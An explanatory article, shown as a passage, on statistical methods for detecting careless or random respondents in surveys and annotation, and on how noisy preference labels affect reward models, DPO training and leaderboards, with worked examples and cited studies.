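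People can answer consistently without understanding the items, though. Kay also included the meaningless statements "I am ffhjhl" and "I am sqnmmp", expecting their ratings to be unrelated. On Connect the ratings had a correlation of 0.99, because people who didn't know what either statement meant rated both the same.

The choice of cut-offs can matter more than the choice of index. Ulitzsch and colleagues used response time, longest run of identical answers and distance to check the answers of 2,847 German students in PISA, an international education survey. Their strict rule flagged students who averaged under one second per item, gave the same answer throughout or had a distance above the expected 99th percentile. Their looser rule used two seconds, shorter runs and the 95th percentile. The strict rule flagged 282 students (9.9%) and the looser one 650 (22.8%), and there is no way to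 tell from the data which count is closer to the truth.

The strict rule flagged 44 students whom the looser one did not. The researchers applied the indices one after another, so removing more people at the first two steps changed what counted as a typical answer at the third.

### The mixture model

A mixture model treats the data as coming from two or more hidden groups, here attentive and random respondents, and gives each person a probability of belonging to each. Suppose everyone answers *n* two-choice questions. Attentive people get each one right with probability *a*, random respondents with probability 1/2, and a share ε of participants is random. The probability that a participant gives a particular set of answers, of which *k* are right, is

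(1 − ε) × *a*ᵏ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + ε × (1/2)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that the participant is attentive and gives these answers, and the second is the probability that the participant is answering at random and gives these answers. Multiplying the whole expression across participants gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the dataset for given values of ε and *a*. Fitting the model means finding the values that maximize the likelihood.

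The probability that one person is random, given their score, is the second term's share of the total:

*r* = ε(1/2)ⁿ / [(1 − ε)*a*ᵏ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + ε(1/2)ⁿ].

This is called the posterior probability, because it applies after seeing the person's answers. The prior probability, before seeing them, is ε.

Suppose respondents answer 20 two-choice questions, with 20% of them answering at random and the rest getting each question right with probability 0.8. An attentive respondent gives a particular set of 12 right and 8 wrong answers with probability 0.8¹² × 0.2⁸, or about 0.18 in a million. A random respondent gives it with probability 0.5²⁰, or about 0.95 in a million. Multiplying these by each group's share of respondents, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.14 and 0.19 in a million. Someone who scores 12 is therefore random with probability 0.19/(0.14 + 0.19), or about 58%.

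| Score out of 20 | Probability of being random if attentive people score 80% | If attentive people score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.7% | 46% |
| 10 | 96% | 27% |
| 12 | 58% | 14% |
| 14 | 8% | 7% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 3% |

On the easier test, each answer that is right instead of wrong multiplies the odds that a person is attentive by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a few answers change the odds a lot. On the harder test, it multiplies them by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Someone who gets half the hard questions right has the score expected from random guessing, but is still probably an attentive person who found the questions difficult.

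If a researcher flags everyone who is more likely random than not, the cut-off on the easier test is a score of 12, which catches 87% of random respondents and wrongly flags 3% of attentive ones. On the harder test the cut-off falls to 7, which catches only 13% of random respondents. The researcher would need about 200 hard questions to separate the groups as well as 20 easy ones do. No statistical method that uses only right and wrong answers can avoid this.

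### Estimating the model with EM

Researchers don't normally know ε or *a*. If they knew who was random, they could calculate both directly, and if they knew both, they could calculate each person's probability of being random. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at ε and *a* and alternates between these two calculations.

1. **Expectation step.** Use the current ε and *a* to calculate each person's probability *r* of being random.
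2. **Maximisation step.** Set ε to the average of these probabilities. Set *a* to the average accuracy, counting each person with weight 1 − *r*.

Suppose five people score 17, 16, 14, 12 and 10 out of 20, and the starting guess is ε = 20% and *a* = 80%. The expectation step gives them probabilities of being random of 0.1%, 0.5%, 8%, 58% and 96%. These average 32%, which becomes the new ε. The person who scored 10 hardly counts towards attentive accuracy and the person who scored 12 counts a little less than half, so the new *a* is 76%. The algorithm recalculates the five probabilities with these values and continues until the numbers stop changing. A real analysis would need hundreds of people.

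No round of EM can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Researchers therefore run it from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

The model also needs several answers from each person, because very different mixtures of people can produce the same average, and only the spread of individual scores can distinguish those mixtures.

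### Choosing the number of groups

A model with more groups always fits at least as well, so researchers need a penalty for complexity. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = (number of estimated parameters) × ln(number of participants) − 2 ln(likelihood).

The model with the lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is preferred. The one-group model estimates only *a*, and the two-group model also estimates ε. With 500 participants, the extra parameter adds ln(500), or about 6.2, to the BIC, so the second group has to raise the log-likelihood by more than half that, about 3.1, for the two-group model to be preferred.

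Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, tested this method on rating scales, where there are no right answers. An attentive person's rating depends on the trait being measured (θ) and on the item (*j*), while a careless person's depends only on a general liking for high or low options (ζ):

attentive: P(rating is *k* or higher) = 1/(1 + exp[−(αⱼθ + βⱼₖ)])

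careless: P(rating is *k* or higher) = 1/(1 + exp[−(ζ + βₖ)]).

Here αⱼ measures how strongly item *j* reflects the trait, and the β values measure how readily people choose each option. The formula for careless respondents has no *j*, because someone who hasn't read the items can't treat them differently.

The researchers simulated questionnaires of 5, 10 or 20 items with 500 respondents, and made 10% of the respondents careless in some datasets and none in others. They fitted the two-group model to each dataset from 25 random starting points. The BIC never favoured the two-group model when no respondents were careless. When some were, it usually favoured that model with 20 items, but with short scales this often required items that people endorse at very different rates or items with opposite wording.

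Estimates of the careless group's size were less reliable. On five-item scales with similar items, all worded in the same direction, the estimate averaged up to 14% when the true share was 10%. When the careless respondents were straightliners, the average fell as low as 6%, and adding items made the underestimate worse. Uglanova and colleagues recommend at least ten items, preferably with mixed wording. By that standard, the short rating scales common in chatbot studies are poorly suited to a mixture model.

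These simulations also favored the method because the attentive respondents followed the model's formula exactly. Real participants differ in ways that a model may not include. In the 20-question example, an honest participant who is right only 60% of the time has a 58% chance of scoring 12 or less, in which case the model will class them as random. Adding a third group for such people, or letting ability vary continuously in the formula, reduces the problem. The BIC can compare only the models that a researcher fits, so a better BIC for two groups than for one does not show that the second group is careless.

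### Adding response times

Timings are most useful when the questions are too hard for accuracy to reveal much. Ulitzsch and colleagues built a mixture model in which attentive and careless people differ in both their answers and their speed. It works with the logarithm of the time a person takes over an item, since times have a long tail of slow responses:

attentive: ln(time) ~ Normal(βⱼ − τᵢ − γ*d*, σ²)

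careless: ln(time) ~ Normal(β₀, σ₀²).

For an attentive person, the expected time depends on how long item *j* usually takes (βⱼ) and how fast person *i* works (τᵢ). It also falls as *d*, the distance between the person's position and the middle of the item's scale, increases, because people with strong views answer faster. Careless times depend on neither the person nor the item. The model requires βⱼ to be at least as large as β₀, but the distributions of attentive and careless times can overlap, so the model needs no cut-off between fast and slow.

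For the answers themselves, attentive people follow an ordinary rating-scale model, while careless people choose option *k* with a fixed probability κₖ that the model estimates. People can also be attentive on one screen and careless on the next:

P(person *i* is attentive on screen *s*) = 1/(1 + exp[−(ψᵢ − ιₛ)]),

where ψᵢ is the person's general attentiveness and ιₛ is how hard it is to stay attentive on that screen. If *w* stands for this probability, the likelihood for one screen is *w* times the probability of the answers and times under attention, plus 1 − *w* times their probability under carelessness.

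A simplified example shows how much response times can help. Suppose attentive people typically take 8 seconds per question and random respondents take 2, the natural log of the time has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups, and speed is unrelated to score within each group. On the hard test, a person who scored 10 had a 27% chance of being random, based on the score alone. That chance rises to 65% if they typically took 3 seconds per question and falls to 4% if they typically took 6.

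In the German PISA data, the full model classified 6.3% of answers as careless, a smaller share than either set of cut-offs had indicated. The share was 8% on a seven-item screen about environmental problems and 4% on a five-item screen about enjoying science. Careless answers typically took about 2.1 seconds.

These results relied on a separate time for each item, which survey software often doesn't record. The researchers also adapted the model to use the total time per screen, but in a simulation with 5% careless respondents, this version typically estimated 9.4%. On the PISA data, it estimated between 8% and 13%, depending on how they calculated the time. Anyone planning to use timings should therefore record them for each item.

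Timings also help identify people whose attention fades. *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection* acknowledges that a model with one label per person can miss someone who starts carefully and then gives up. For studies that question people several times a day, *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates* (Vogelsmeier, Uglanova and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a model in which each person can switch between attentive and careless states from one questionnaire to the next.

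### Labels without known answers

In many labelling projects nobody knows the right answers, which seems to rule out measuring anyone's accuracy. Agreement between annotators can replace them. Suppose three annotators judge whether replies are harmful, and their mistakes are independent. If their accuracies are *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and they are equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies, the first two agree with probability

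[1 + (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)]/2.

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 52% of replies, and each agrees with annotator 3 on 58%. Doubling these figures and subtracting 1 gives products of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16. Then (2*a*₃ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, so annotator 3 is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time.

Weighting labels by these accuracies can overturn a majority vote. Suppose both weaker annotators call a reply safe, annotator 3 calls it harmful, and half of all replies are harmful. The probability of these labels is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if the reply is safe and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if it is harmful, so the reply has an 80% probability of being harmful.

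Dawid and Skene generalised this reasoning in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Their model gives each annotator a table of error rates, θᵢ(*x* | *t*), which is the probability that annotator *i* gives label *x* when the true label is *t*. If a share πₜ of items has true label *t*, the likelihood for one item is

Σₜ πₜ × Πᵢ θᵢ(*xᵢ* | *t*),

where Σ adds up the possible true labels and Π multiplies across annotators. The expectation step estimates the probability of each true label from the current error rates, and the maximisation step recalculates the error rates from those probabilities. An annotator who always clicks "safe" has the same row of probabilities whatever the truth, so their labels have no influence on the result.

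With five possible labels, this model needs 20 separate error rates for each annotator, which is too many if each one has labelled only a few items. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler description. On each item, an annotator either knows the true label and reports it, with probability *cᵢ*, or ignores the item and draws a label from a personal habit *gᵢ*:

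P(annotator *i* gives *x* when the truth is *t*) = *cᵢ* × [1 if *x* = *t*, otherwise 0] + (1 − *cᵢ*) × *gᵢ*(*x*).

This takes five numbers per annotator instead of 20. Because *gᵢ* can take any shape, the model covers random clicking and a fixed preference for one label equally well. But it doesn't account for honest mistakes, so a careful annotator who finds the task hard looks the same as one who sometimes doesn't bother.

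Both models can misjudge accuracy when annotators make the same mistakes for a reason unrelated to the correct answer. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 paste every item into the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, while annotator 3 works carefully and is right 90% of the time. The first two agree on every item, and each agrees with the third on 66%. The same calculation then gives the first two an accuracy of 100% and the third 66%. Methods designed to find random respondents can thus rate AI-assisted answers above careful human ones. Including a few items with known answers would reveal the error.

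### Comparisons between two replies

For preference labels, the standard model is Bradley–Terry, which gives each item a positive score λ and sets the probability that item *i* beats item *j* at λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). The items may be chatbots, single replies or compressed images. The basic version treats all annotators as equally reliable. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, add a quality *q* for each annotator:

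P(annotator ranks *i* above *j*) = *q* × λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ) + (1 − *q*) × 1/2.

An annotator with *q* = 0.7 makes a real judgement 70% of the time and otherwise chooses at random between the two items. The expectation step estimates the probability that each choice was a real judgement. If *q* is 0.8 and the current scores give the chosen item a 90% chance of winning, that probability is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10), or 88%. If the chosen item had only a 10% chance of winning, the probability falls to 44%. The maximisation step then updates the scores and the qualities, using these probabilities as weights.

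An older model, CrowdBT, instead estimates the probability that an annotator agrees with the true preference, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains. If that probability is η, then

P(annotator ranks *i* above *j*) = η × λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ) + (1 − η) × λⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ).

The two formulas are equivalent when *q* = 2η − 1, except that η can fall below 1/2. If someone misreads the instructions and keeps picking the worse item, CrowdBT can therefore reverse their choices, while the coin-flip model can only ignore them.

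Estimates for annotators with few comparisons are unstable, so researchers constrain them. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) adds a "virtual annotator" to CrowdBT, and *E³mo-Bench* (2026) starts by assuming that annotators are fairly reliable but imperfect. *E³mo-Bench* also warns that the resulting number is a model-based estimate, not a measurement of any annotator's accuracy.

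Aczel and colleagues tested their model on human comparisons of 28 image-compression systems. Some raters had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and screen, and others had not taken them. The researchers repeatedly resampled the raters and counted how often each method picked the system that topped an official leaderboard.

| Raters | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT | With coin-flip quality |
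|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Both together | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Modelling rater quality helped a great deal when some raters were poor, but screened raters with the ordinary model still did far better than unscreened raters with the best model. The benefit was mostly in finding the winner, since the three methods' complete rankings matched the leaderboard about equally well. Two of the three authors worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the data, although the leaderboard was an outside standard.

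Aczel and colleagues also report that raters with high estimated quality agreed more with the final ranking. This is weak support, because the model estimates quality largely from such agreement.

### Ordinary users as annotators

*Users as Annotators* applies the same idea to chatbot users who occasionally choose between two replies. A company can't give these users test questions, so the paper proposes generating the two replies with models of unequal quality. The earlier formula for attentiveness (η) then applies if *p* is replaced with μ (mu), the proportion of the time that attentive people prefer the stronger model's reply.

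With μ = 0.98, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 49 times in 50, and a random user picks it about 25 times. With μ = 0.74, the attentive user picks it 37 times, so the two users are harder to tell apart. If both replies come from the same model, there is no difference between the two users' results.

The algorithm doesn't look at the prompts or replies, only at how often each user picks the stronger model. In the simplest version there are two kinds of user, casual and attentive. The expectation step calculates each user's probability of being casual, as in the 20-question example. The maximisation step sets each group's attentiveness to

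η = (2 × share of picks for the stronger model − 1)/(2μ − 1),

where the share counts each user by their probability of belonging to the group.

The experiment simulated 400 users who each made 50 choices. Each choice came from a reward model when the user was attentive and from a coin flip otherwise. The researchers kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on their choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. They then measured how often the trained model's replies beat the original model's.

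| Preference for the stronger model (μ) | Trained on all users | On users who seemed attentive | On users known to be attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering recovered over half of the possible improvement in the first two cases and none in the third. In a test on other prompts, the gain was 6 points with one mix of users and 1 point with another. The best share of users to discard was higher when more of them were casual, because a strict filter wastes good data when most people are attentive.

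All the users were simulated, and their behavior matched the algorithm's assumptions exactly. A real user might prefer the weaker model's replies because they are shorter, and the algorithm would treat that preference as inattention.

The method also needs a value for μ. If users pick the stronger model 60% of the time, they may all be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or all have an attentiveness of 0.2 with μ = 1. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and collecting more choices would not distinguish them. The paper suggests having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. With 50 labels and a true μ of 0.74, the margin of error is about 0.12. If users then picked the stronger model 62% of the time, their average attentiveness could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 1. An error in μ hardly affects which users look most attentive, so the filter can work even when the estimated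 amount of carelessness is badly wrong.

### Deleting, weighting or modelling

Once researchers have a probability that each person is responding at random, the simplest step is to delete everyone above a cut-off. This is safe enough when attentive and random respondents are far apart in accuracy. In the example with attentive accuracy of 80%, deleting everyone who is probably random raises the average from 74% to 80.3%. With attentive accuracy of 60%, it raises the average only from 58% to 59.2%, because most random respondents remain.

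Deleting respondents biases the results when researchers use the outcome to decide whom to delete. Suppose a tool raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on 20 questions, and nobody answers at random. A researcher removes everyone who scored 10 or less because they did no better than chance. This removes 24% of the people without the tool but only 5% of those with it, and the rest average 64.7% and 71.1%. The measured gain is now less than 6.5 points instead of 10, a bigger loss than if 30% of the participants had answered at random and the researcher had kept them all. It is better to judge attentiveness from timings or from other questions that the tool can't affect.

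Weighting keeps everyone but counts each person by their probability of being attentive, 1 − *r*. Someone with a 58% chance of being random counts as 0.42 of a participant. If the model is right, this recovers the attentive average of 80% or 60% without the distortion of a cut-off. But ordinary formulas for the margin of error treat the estimated weights as known, so the result looks more precise than it is.

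A third approach estimates the effect within the mixture model. Each group *g* in the experiment gets its own random share and its own attentive accuracy:

P(a particular set of answers with *k* right, in group *g*) = (1 − ε_g) × *a*_gᵏ(1 − *a*_g)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + ε_g × (1/2)ⁿ.

The tool's effect is the difference in accuracy between attentive respondents who had the tool and attentive respondents who didn't. This estimate allows for one group being more careless than the other, and its margin of error can include the uncertainty about who was random. If the researcher instead assumes that attentive respondents are equally accurate in both groups, the lower-scoring group will look more random just because it lacked the tool.

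Even a correct model estimates the effect among attentive people, who may not be typical. In the PISA data, the more attentive students reported enjoying science slightly more and being slightly more aware of environmental problems (correlations of 0.17 and 0.24). Deleting the careless students would leave a sample somewhat keener on science than German students overall. Ulitzsch and colleagues' model estimates attentiveness and these attitudes together, so it can account for the relationship.

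Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, tried to estimate the attentive average without assuming anything about how careless people answer. The method, ExHuber, treats the observed scores as a mixture

(1 − ε) × (attentive distribution) + ε × Q,

where Q can have any shape. It averages over the possible values of ε and Q instead of choosing one, and it never decides which individuals are careless.

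Kim compared it with other methods on simulated ten-item questionnaires. Deleting people with long runs of identical answers worked only for straightliners. ExHuber stayed accurate for straightliners and for people who repeated patterns such as 1-2-3-4-5, even when they made up 40% of the sample, because their total scores clustered at a few values. When people answered at random, their totals resembled those of attentive people, and every method had some error. The two-group mixture model did best on random answers when at least 20% of respondents were careless, because it could use inconsistencies between individual answers, which don't show up in a total.

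ExHuber did less well on real data. Kim analysed personality questionnaires from 394 crowdworkers and used the 258 who had passed two attention checks as a standard. On a scale from 0 to 1, conscientiousness averaged 0.668 in the full sample and 0.710 in the standard. ExHuber estimated 0.701 and the two-group model 0.702. Agreeableness averaged 0.652 in the full sample and 0.688 in the standard. The two-group model estimated 0.677, but ExHuber estimated 0.645, which was slightly further from the standard than the uncorrected average. ExHuber avoids assumptions about careless answers, but this makes it less accurate when those answers overlap with attentive ones. For most studies with item-level data, the two-group model is the better choice.

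### Do the hidden groups really contain careless people?

The basic model assumes that careless people choose every option equally often, but they usually don't. In the PISA data, 75% of careless answers fell on the two middle options, compared with the 50% expected from uniform clicking. Estimating the probability of each option, as Ulitzsch and colleagues did, removes this assumption with little downside.

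Straightliners, who choose the same option every time, are harder to identify with this model. If 14 of the 20 statements on a true/false test are true, a person who always clicks "true" scores 14. In the example with attentive accuracy of 80%, the model gives that person only an 8% chance of being random. A researcher can use equal numbers of true and false statements, or add a separate group for straightliners to the model. Uglanova and colleagues' model allows extreme preferences for one option in its careless group so that the group includes straightliners too, but it still undercounted them.

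Minority opinions pose a deeper problem for preference labels. Suppose 80% of annotators like detailed replies and pick them 80% of the time, while the other 20% like short replies and pick the detailed one only 20% of the time. Across everyone, detailed replies win 68% of comparisons. A model with a coin-flip quality for each annotator will tend to give the minority a quality near zero, and the estimated preference for detail will rise towards 80%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and gives every single comparison its own reliability *w*:

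P(reported label) = *w* × P(true preference matches it) + (1 − *w*) × P(true preference is the opposite).

The method has as many weights as labels, so the data alone can't determine the weights. It therefore assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalises departures from this assumption. The assumption favours the majority's view by design.

Showing annotators some pairs twice helps distinguish those who disagree with the majority from those who answer at random, because dissenters usually repeat their choices. Researchers can also fit a model with two groups of attentive annotators who have different preferences, and check whether it fits the data better than a model with a single preference and some noise. Neither method corrects a bias that most annotators share, such as favouring items from a particular group, because any model in this family will treat that bias as the true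 preference.

Researchers can test whether a model detects carelessness by including respondents they know to be careless, as Uglanova and colleagues did. In their simulations, the model correctly classified over 90% of attentive respondents in every condition, but the share of careless respondents it detected varied widely with the length and wording of the scale. Such tests show what a model can detect if careless people behave as the researchers assume.

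The same team therefore applied the model to real data, the personality questionnaires that Douglas and colleagues had collected from 2,076 people on four platforms. The model classed 47% of Mechanical Turk participants and 88% of Prolific participants as attentive on the extraversion items, and 59% and 95% on the openness items. Attention checks showed a much smaller gap, 86% against 97%. Since other evidence suggests that these platforms differ greatly, the model probably detected carelessness that the checks had missed.

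However, individual classifications matched the attention checks poorly, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.20. This may be partly because 71% of participants passed exactly four of the five checks, which left little variation to match. The model classed 62% of people as attentive on all five scales and 8% as careless on all five, but its classification of 29% changed from one scale to another. Some of them may have drifted in and out of attention, but a researcher would be unwise to reject anyone's work on the basis of one scale.

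Researchers can test the model on their own data by planting simulated random clickers, straightliners and people who stay near the midpoint, then counting how many it flags. Supervised participants who answer the same questions can show how often it flags attentive people. With these two rates, researchers can estimate ε, the share of random respondents, from the share flagged in the real sample. If the model flags 87% of planted random respondents, 3% of supervised participants and 20% of the real sample, ε is about (20 − 3)/(87 − 3), or 20%. If it flags only 13% of the planted respondents, as on the hard test, a small error in any of the three rates changes the estimate so much that it is better to try a range of values for ε.

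## Preference labels, reward models and leaderboards

Random answers shrink a measured preference without reversing it. If 80% of attentive annotators prefer an openly uncertain reply to a bluff, and 20% of all annotators click at random, the uncertain reply wins 74% of the time, so it still comes out ahead with enough labels.

Most reward models learn from such labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. Their scores are the logarithms of the λ values used earlier, so the gap between two replies depends on how often one beats the other:

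score gap = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

The gap is 1.39 when *p* is 80% and 1.05 when it is 74%, so random clicks have removed about a quarter of it.

When developers train the language model on these scores, they usually penalise it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Random clicks shrink the score gaps for strong preferences by a larger factor than those for weak ones, so weakening this penalty can't fully undo the damage. Suppose 95% of attentive annotators want the model to refuse to explain bomb-making and 60% like a cheerful tone. Without random clicks, the first gap is about seven times the second (2.94 against 0.41). With 20% random clicks, it is less than six times as large (1.82 against 0.32). Training will still favour refusal more strongly than cheerfulness, but by less than the annotators did.

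### When random labels do more than shrink a preference

Many datasets have only one label per comparison. In the first example, a single label matches the majority's preference 80% of the time without random clicks and 74% with them. A majority vote of three annotators matches it 90% and 83% of the time. A reward model can average over thousands of similar prompts, so mistakes on common kinds of prompt largely cancel out, but mistakes on rare kinds are less likely to. If a dataset has 11 comparisons on an obscure subject and the true preference is 60%, most of the labels will favor the wrong response 25% of the time even if everyone is attentive, and 29% of the time with 20% random clicks, so having so few labels does more damage here than the random clicks.

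Careless annotators who follow a habit do more damage to preference labels than those who click at random. Suppose 60% of attentive annotators prefer the shorter of two replies, but 20% of all annotators skim and pick the longer one. The shorter reply then wins only 0.8 × 60 = 48% of the time, and the reward model learns the opposite of what most attentive annotators prefer. If the same 20% clicked at random, the shorter reply would win 58% of the time. When a majority *p* of attentive annotators prefer one reply, careless annotators who always pick the other reverse the result once their share of all annotators passes 1 − 1/(2*p*), which is 17% in this case.

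Random clicks can also create a false preference if they are concentrated on some prompts. Suppose annotators prefer the longer reply 70% of the time on programming questions and the shorter one 70% of the time on everyday questions, with equal numbers of each, so neither length has an overall advantage. Because checking code is tedious, they choose at random in half of the programming comparisons. The longer reply now wins 60% of those comparisons and still 30% of the others, or 45% overall. A reward model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of question will learn a general preference for short replies that the annotators do not have.

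### Agreement between annotators

Early projects reported fairly modest agreement. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite 76% for comparisons of summaries and 73% for replies to general instructions. Choosing at random would give 50%.

These figures are weak evidence of how many annotators were careless. By the agreement formula given earlier, 73% agreement could mean that 32% of annotators clicked at random and the rest agreed perfectly. It could also mean that 12% clicked at random and the rest agreed 80% of the time, or that everyone was careful but disagreed on 27% of comparisons.

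Even careful people can disagree widely. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, recruited four computer science students who cared about the work, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students judged answers to open questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was low even when one answer came from a much stronger model. If anonymous crowdworkers had agreed this little, a manager would probably have concluded that they were careless.

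### Experiments that swap labels on purpose

Researchers usually simulate noise by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some comparisons. A random click picks the wrong reply half the time, so swapping 10% of labels does as much damage as random clicks on 20% of comparisons, and swapping 30% does as much as random clicks on 60%. These swaps are on top of any mistakes already in the dataset.

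Shen and colleagues trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of labels swapped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. That makes them look very robust, but the lower figure is worse than it sounds, because a model whose best accuracy is 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing at random. The models also became less confident, with predictions moving towards 50%. Accuracy doesn't measure this change because it counts only which reply scores higher.

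*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) also measured the score gaps, using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The average gap halved for DeBERTa when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for the larger Gemma-2-2B when about 33% were wrong, but accuracy did not fall at the same rate. Random clicking would produce those error rates if it accounted for about 33% and 65% of labels, respectively.

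In the same experiments, the correlation between a reply's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when the researchers swapped half of them. Swapping half the labels leaves no information about which reply is better, and the swaps were unrelated to length. The reward model trained on these labels still tended to give longer replies higher scores, rather than scoring replies at random.

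Label noise does the most harm where the judgement is hard. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded preferences. With 25% random labels, the model scored 80% on RewardBench and 66% on RM-Bench, two standard tests of reward models, and remained competitive with a model trained on the original labels. With only random labels, it scored 53% and 45%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on safety questions held up well until the labels were fully random, while accuracy on difficult chat and reasoning questions fell more. Tired annotators are probably also most tempted to guess on those difficult questions.

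The pattern of mistakes can matter much more than their number. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random swaps with swaps that depended on reply length. The table gives the accuracy of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF with DPO and with GAPO, the paper's own more robust method.

| Labels swapped | DPO, random swaps | DPO, length-dependent swaps | GAPO, length-dependent swaps |
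|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

With the original labels, DPO did 13 points better than a coin toss. Swapping 10% of labels at random reduced that lead by one point, while swapping 10% according to length removed nearly all of it. The figures don't fall steadily, so differences of two or three points are probably chance, but the difference between random and length-based swapping is much larger. It took more swapped labels to bring GAPO down to the same level.

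*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also made the probability of a swap depend on features of the replies, including length. Accuracy dropped sharply for every existing method it tested, and DPO was among the most fragile. The paper's own method learns to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, and these estimates closely matched the true probabilities. However, the researchers generated the mistakes themselves, and real annotators' mistakes may not follow a rule that a model can learn so easily.

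Developers ultimately care about the trained language model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compared models trained by DPO on partly swapped labels with one trained on the original labels. The model trained with 10% of labels swapped won 45.9% of comparisons, and the one with 30% swapped won 34.5%, where 50% would mean the two models were equally good. A reward model judged the comparisons, not people. Random clicks choose the wrong label about half the time, so a dataset with 20% random clicks has about 10% of its labels swapped, and the 45.9% result suggests a modest loss.

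The paper's own method won 53% to 55% of the time against the model trained by DPO on the original labels, and did slightly better as the number of swaps rose. Undoing every swap would have made the two training sets identical, so some of the gain must have another cause. The original labels may contain mistakes that the method also corrects, or the method may train better than DPO.

### Do the labels record preferences at all?

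All these experiments assume that there was a correct label to swap. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, using two datasets. In the first, PRISM, people talked to chatbots and rated their replies. The second is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Prolific participants rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be for an AI to answer them helpfully.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to near-identical prompts. The replies were also identical in 65 of these cases, and in 44 of those 65 they came from the same model. The scores in these 44 cases differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

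The researchers then judged the likely cause of each difference. They classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, where the person had no opinion. Another 14 were "constructed preferences", which people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That reply could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases looked like errors, such as when one person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the question. The last looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

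The 57% is a share of the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues chose because the scores differed, not of all labels. They acknowledge that this selection can't show how common non-attitudes are. The causes of the differences are also uncertain. The researchers classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. But someone who wasn't reading would have produced the same scores, and someone who scored a greeting by comparing it with other replies they had just seen might have done so too.

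Their wider counts for PRISM are hard to interpret. The main text reports that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, while an appendix reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. They matched pairs by prompt, so these counts can include different replies to the same prompt, which may deserve different scores.

PluriHarms gives better evidence because it includes the consistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

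In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse than the other. In 7.9% of 392 cases, people rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent or worse, so others might classify some pairs differently.

### Could inattention explain it?

Ghafouri and colleagues have evidence against this explanation beyond the passed attention checks. The inconsistencies depended on wording and subject, and persisted among people who rated clear-cut prompts sensibly. Participants' backgrounds and personalities did not predict who would be inconsistent, and there was no separate cluster of bad annotators.

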